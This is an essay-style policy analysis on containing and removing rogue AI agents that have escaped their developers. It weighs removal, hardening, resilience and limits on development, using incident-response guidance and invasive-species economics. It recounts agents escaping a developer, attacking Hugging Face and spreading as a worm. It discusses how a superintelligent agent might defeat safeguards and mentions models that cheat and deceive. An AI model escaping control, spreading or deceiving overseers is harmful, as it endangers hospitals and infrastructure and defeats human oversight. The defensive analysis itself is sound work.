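Bernardi and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that adaptation shouldn't give developers freedom to make risky deployment decisions and that controls on AI models remain crucial. Jackson likewise says the case for resilience isn't an argument against prevention. These recommendations are sensible, but developers may not follow them.

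Kapoor and Narayanan list among the advantages of resilience that it doesn't impose costs on AI companies. This is reasonable when a criminal misuses a company's product, since the company didn't commit the crime. It is less convincing when the company's own agents escape, because the company is responsible and has less reason to be careful if hospitals and taxpayers pay for the preparations.

Making developers pay for the harm their escaped agents do would reduce the moral hazard, provided victims could prove whose agents were involved. Moral hazard is not a reason to prefer removal to resilience, because a government that became very good at removing rogue agents would also give developers less reason to avoid careless releases.

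### Would the repairs come in time?

Bernardi and colleagues concede that society may adapt too slowly. Society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and AI could create new problems much faster. Some of the damage may also be irreversible.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame part of the delay on how governments work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, while a president acting alone can sometimes restrict an AI company. They think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, but don't claim this will be easy.

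Developers could give organizations more time to prepare by releasing new models in stages, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to new models may not add much more time than that. A few months is enough for a hospital to disconnect a backup from its network, agree on who can shut the network down, and rehearse a week of working with paper records, but not for a water company to replace an old control system.

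RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding from its research on advanced AI: people need to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Some of this spending would be worthwhile even without rogue agents, because backups and drills also help with storms, ordinary criminals and faulty updates.

### Could a far more capable agent defeat these defences?

An agent much more intelligent than people might get around every fallback they had prepared. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even such an agent would face limits set by mathematics and physics. They propose building defences on those limits, but present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

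In their main example, two people try to exchange a message without letting an AI system read it. The more capable the AI is assumed to be, the more protections are added, ending with a one-time pad. The sender combines each character of the message with one from a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Without the key, the scrambled text reveals nothing about which message of that length the sender wrote, so greater intelligence doesn't help to decode it.

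The AI could still steal the key, read the message on the recipient's computer, or persuade someone to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI has a 10% chance of fooling each of three people independently, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three. The protection is much weaker if they all trust the same forged document. Failed attempts could at least alert the defenders, which fits Vermeer and Heitzenrater's aim of delaying and exposing an attacker rather than making a system invulnerable.

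A secret message is also much easier to protect than a hospital, which has to admit patients, receive deliveries and install software from outside. Even physical separation from the internet has failed to stop human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no internet connection. An agent that could design a new weapon might also do enormous harm without accessing the hospital's computers.

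These problems limit how much protection resilience can offer against a superintelligent agent, but less capable agents can also do serious damage. An ordinary permission setting stopped one of OpenAI's agents from reading Hugging Face's stored secrets. Defences that a much stronger system could defeat may still work against current agents and slow down the next ones.

However, some resilience policies could make a stronger agent more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of measures includes promoting competition through openly released models, which they acknowledge might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

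For rogue agents, the conflict begins well before superintelligence. Open models can help a small hospital's security team find flaws, but agents can also install them on hacked computers, as the Toronto worm and Palisade's experiments showed. Offline backups and manual controls avoid this trade-off because they don't help an agent run or spread.

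## Which measures should come first, and how should money be divided among them?

The right priorities depend on how far ahead the defender is planning. A hospital with rogue agents on its servers now can't begin by replacing its old equipment, while a government planning a ten-year budget probably shouldn't spend all of it on response teams.

### The order of work during an incident

NIST, the US standards agency, treats removal and repair as parts of the same job in its general advice on responding to computer intrusions. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises responders to contain an incident first, meaning they stop it from expanding. They then delete malicious software, disable accounts the intruder has taken over and fix every exploited flaw. After that, they rebuild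 systems or restore them from clean backups, and deal with the root cause before putting anything back into service.

Containment should come first because removing the agents and repairing the weaknesses take time. Suppose agents start on ten hosts and double that number every day, while responders need five days to work out how they got in. Without containment, the agents would be on 320 hosts after those five days. Cutting the connections they use to reach new hosts could keep the number near ten, even before responders delete any agents.

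Responders have to close the entry point because a deleted agent can come back through it, as the Mirai malware did within minutes on vulnerable laboratory devices. The 2012 version of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* warned that attackers often target a compromised system again, or attack other systems in the same organisation in a similar way.

Fixing the flaw without removing the intruder also fails. In July 2025, attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint, and stealing cryptographic keys from the servers. A stolen key can keep working after the owner installs the patch. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told owners to replace the keys, install the patch and then replace the keys again. The first replacement shuts out anyone holding an old key, and the second presumably shuts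 out anyone who stole a new key before the patch was installed. CISA also wanted owners to search their systems by hand for signs of a break-in.

The same problem came back a year later. ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* compares a newer wave of thefts with the 2025 attacks and with a 2023 case involving a stolen Microsoft signing key. In the earlier cases, the intruders kept their access after the fix until the owners replaced the keys. According to National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026), US and British agencies also confirmed that malware called Firestarter could survive reboots and software updates on Cisco firewalls. Attackers had broken into those firewalls before September 2025, so a later patch fixed the weakness but did not remove the intruders.

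Responders also have to find out how far the intruder has spread. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on unmonitored machines. OpenAI's first search missed a running version of its own model. If a very sophisticated intruder's methods are only partly known, responders may need to replace the hardware of every affected system, according to NIST.

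Some of the advice needs adjusting for rogue agents. The 2012 guide describes malware that regularly contacts another machine and may destroy the data on its host if contact fails, so disconnecting the host could trigger the damage. A capable agent could set up something similar. Responders would then want an offline backup before disconnecting anything important, provided that making one didn't leave the agents free to spread.

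The same guide tells responders not to get distracted by tracing the attacking machine, which can be "a time-consuming and futile process". That is sensible when the attacker is a criminal abroad, but a developer may be able to stop all of its escaped agents at once, so tracing them is worth some effort if other staff can handle containment meanwhile.

The other difference is speed. The attack on Hugging Face left little time to discuss a response. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising their internet and cloud providers to contain certain incidents automatically. They also advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. For rogue agents, it would make sense to start with machines that hold keys to other systems or have chips powerful enough to run a model.

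### When hardening pays for itself

Once the emergency is over, the choice is mostly about money. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender can suppress a population of agents by removal for 10 units a year. Hardening would suppress it equally well but cost 30 units in the first year and 6 in each later year.

After t years, removal has cost 10t and hardening has cost 30 + 6(t − 1). The totals meet when

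10t = 30 + 6(t − 1)

which gives t = 6. Each approach has then cost 60 units. After ten years, removal has cost 100 and hardening 84.

Small changes in the assumptions can move that date a long way.

| Assumption | Cost of the hardening plan | When it becomes cheaper than removal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30, then 6 a year | After year 6 |
| Defenders also pay for removal in the first year | 40, then 6 a year | In year 9 |
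| Defences decay faster, so upkeep costs more | 30, then 9 a year | After year 21 |
| Defenders must start again every five years | 30, then 6 a year for four years, repeated | Never |
| Hardening also prevents 3 units of ordinary crime a year from year 2 | 30, then a net 3 a year | In year 4 |

The second row covers an early attack. If hardening takes a year, agents can spread in the meantime. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they do 80 units of harm in that year, and that removal would prevent it. The expected loss is 20 units, so it is worth paying 10 for a year of removal while the hardening is under way, even though hardening is cheaper in the long run.

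Decay seriously threatens the case for hardening. In November 2026, *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026) reported that CISA had added two more flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations use this product to give staff secure remote access, so it is itself part of their defences. ComplexDiscovery describes a new federal directive with deadlines as short as three days for some patches. Meeting such deadlines requires staff who are always available, and their pay belongs in the annual cost of hardening.

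The last row may matter just as much, but it favours hardening. A new password system keeps out human thieves as well as agents, whereas a team that specialises in hunting rogue agents has less to do if none appear. This makes hardening easier to justify when nobody knows how likely a rogue population is. Removal teams have some of the same advantage if they also respond to ordinary intrusions.

A defender who could earn a good return on the money elsewhere should also be less willing to pay in advance. In the starting example, hardening costs an extra 20 units in the first year and saves 4 a year afterwards. Without interest, it pays for itself in year six. At an interest rate of 5%, it does so in year seven, and at 20% it never fully pays for itself. A company that expects large, quick returns may therefore choose removal every year, which can be rational for the company even when society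 would prefer hardening.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The example above assumes that both approaches suppress the agents equally well, so that only their costs differ. In *Controlling Established Invaders*, Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) reviewed research on the economics of controlling invasive species. They concluded that an objective should include both the costs of control and the damage the invader does, but that uncertainty about each makes this hard in practice. Every number in this section is subject to the same uncertainty.

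Including damage usually leads to a mixed budget, because the first money spent on each side tends to prevent the most harm. Suppose the first 5 units of money spent on removal prevent 20 units of harm, the next 5 prevent 8 and the next 5 prevent 3. For hardening, the figures are 12, 10 and 7. A defender with 15 units to spend should put 5 into removal and 10 into hardening, which prevents 42 units of harm. Spending everything on removal would prevent 31, and spending it all on hardening would prevent 29.

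This method can go wrong near the threshold at which a population dies out, because a little extra effort there can achieve much more than the same amount did earlier. If two separate networks each need 10 units of effort to eliminate their agents, a defender with 10 units may do better to clear one network completely than to weaken the agents in both. This works only if the cleared network can keep out agents from the other.

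### When removal has to wait for restoration

In San Francisco Bay, removing an invasive plant quickly could harm one of the species that conservationists are trying to save. UC Davis' *Invasive vs. endangered species* (2014) explains that the California clapper rail, a marsh bird now called Ridgway's rail, has come to depend on an invasive cordgrass, hybrid Spartina, for nesting because the bird's native habitat slowly vanished.

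Adam Lampert and colleagues modeled this conflict, which UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery* also describes. If managers cared only about eradicating the invader, or only about restoring native cordgrass, they should eradicate the invader as fast as possible. When they also have to protect the rail, the best plan is to treat the invader less intensively over a longer period, so native plants have time to grow.

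A simplified example shows why. Say a marsh has 100 hectares of invasive cordgrass, and native cordgrass can grow back at 10 hectares a year. Clearing 50 hectares a year would remove the invasive cordgrass in two years but leave the birds only 20 hectares to nest in at that point. Clearing 10 hectares a year would take a decade, but the nesting area would never shrink.

Managers sometimes give up on removal altogether. An effort to eradicate tamarisk, an invasive tree in the southwestern United States, ended because an endangered flycatcher nests in it, according to Innovations Report's *Eradicating invasive species sometimes threatens endangered ones*. Such conflicts were relatively rare in 2014, but Ted Grosholz, one of Lampert's co-authors, expected them to become more common.

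The counterpart for rogue AI is a service that depends on a compromised system. A hospital may need its patient records just when responders want to wipe the server holding them. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to consider the disruption recovery will cause when deciding when to start it. If the hospital has no paper system and no clean replacement server, wiping the server immediately could hurt more patients than the agents would.

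However, the analogy doesn't justify a long delay, because the cordgrass spreads over years, while agents might take over another machine in an hour. Responders could instead cut the server's connections to everything except the wards that need it, watch it closely while others build a replacement, and then switch over. This works only if the agents can't do much harm from inside the isolated system. An agent that could alter the records might be dangerous enough to justify an immediate shutdown.

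A hospital that can already run on paper can shut its server down immediately, so some of the work of restoring service may have to be done before an incident.

### Limiting what AI systems can do

Controlling rogue agents at their source might save money on both removal and hardening. A developer that fixes one test environment can prevent an escape that would threaten thousands of networks. In the model of spread, reducing arrivals helps most before agents have established themselves. The disagreement is over how strict the controls should be.

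David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, proposed some of the strictest measures in his March 2026 Guardian column, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*. The software for turning a chatbot into an agent is open source, and so are many powerful models. People keep handing control to agents even when they don't trust them. Krueger concludes that agents will be difficult to stop, so governments should agree on enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development. With these limits, agents might still go rogue, but they wouldn't be capable of threatening humanity.

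Such limits would help whether the agents came from a careless company, a criminal or a hostile state, and no one would have to identify the culprit. They would also slow the discovery of new flaws, so hardening would stay effective for longer. Krueger made his proposal four months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that timing strengthens the argument that the danger was foreseeable.

But limits on future models wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded. The Toronto worm ran on one of these, so removal and hardening would still be necessary for agents of at least that ability. Enforcing the limits would also require detecting secret training, which gets harder as training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper.

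Krueger's column also mentions milder rules, which could require developers to show that each agent has a clear purpose and is fit for it, and to report when people widely use it for something else. Such rules would probably reduce accidents in ordinary products. They would have helped less in July, when OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards to test hacking.

Limits also have a drawback that is rare with invasive species, because most people want AI agents to exist. The closest ecological case is an invader that people value in one place but that keeps moving into another. Bair, Yackulic and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in the Grand Canyon in *Identifying cost-effective invasive species control to enhance endangered species populations*. They note that eradication is often the best economic solution, but may be neither feasible nor desirable in such a case. Managers may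 then have to keep controlling the invader where it does harm. Openly released models present a similar choice, since they are useful to many people but also a continuing source of possible rogue agents.

### Slowing development and letting outsiders in

The attack on Hugging Face increased support for slower AI development, even inside AI companies. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

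Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that developers may have to pace themselves to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels." On this view, source control is partly a way to gain time for other defences, so its value depends on whether anyone uses that time to strengthen them.

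Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm with motives like those of OpenAI's agents could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for the timing. If the timing is even roughly right, a hardening programme that takes years will need faster measures alongside it.

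The essay proposed that developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that actually cheat and deceive. They would have learned much less from a slowdown in 2023.

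Embedded evaluators are the measure most relevant to early detection. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have questioned the decision to let the run continue after June's alert, or reported it to someone outside the company. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. This amounts to an answer to Krueger that is strongest on enforcement. People who want a halt dispute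 the claim that companies can build AI safely.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one, although Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. If each new model took 120 days to build and the whole wait were added to that, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effects would be smaller, because engineers and older models can keep working in the meantime.

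Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to The Straits Times, the company says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many were serious, but this is the most concrete example so far of a slowdown freeing resources for repairs.

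Critics doubt that companies should set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November would partly address this objection.

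Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's plan for spreading good practices falls short. Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt Anthropic's practices, which works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting rivals to copy them doesn't justify encouraging those rivals to race.

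Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. That would help reduce the moral hazard that both good resilience and good removal can create.

The same commercial pressure makes voluntary pacing fragile. A company that slows down alone bears all the commercial losses, while everyone shares the benefit. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' headline refers to. Even a binding rule for the leading developers wouldn't cover a criminal with a downloaded model. Pacing therefore seems most useful against the next generation of agents, while removal and hardening are needed against the ones people can already run.

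### Matching the measure to the conditions

The table below draws on the incidents, experiments and models covered so far. Its recommendations are inferences, since nobody has tested them against an established rogue population. The rows can conflict. A small group of agents that spreads quickly and exploits unknown flaws calls for immediate containment and removal, and patching would do little to stop it.

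| Condition | If this is the case | Measure to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Slow | Removal | Responders can clear hosts faster than agents take new ones |
| | Fast | Automatic containment, then hardening | Even a large increase in removal barely lowers the number of occupied hosts |
| Agent capability | Agents rely on known flaws and stolen passwords | Patching and replacing keys | Defenders know what to fix |
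| | Agents find unknown flaws | Segmentation, removing unneeded software, resilience, and pacing of newer models | These don't depend on finding each flaw first |
| Number of copies | Few, and traceable | Immediate removal | Complete removal may still be possible |
| | Many, or well hidden | Hardening and resilience, with continued removal | Responders will probably miss some copies |
| Rate of new arrivals | Low | Removal | A cleared network is likely to stay clear for longer |
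| | High, from a few developers | Source control | A few companies can stop most of the arrivals |
| | High, from downloadable models | Hardening | Nobody can recall the models |
| Who owns the weakness | The organisation at risk | Hardening | It can make the repair and gets much of the benefit |
| | A supplier or AI developer | Liability, outside testing and funding for repairs | The organisation at risk can't fix the weakness itself |
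| | Somebody who won't or can't act | Isolation and resilience | The weakness will remain |
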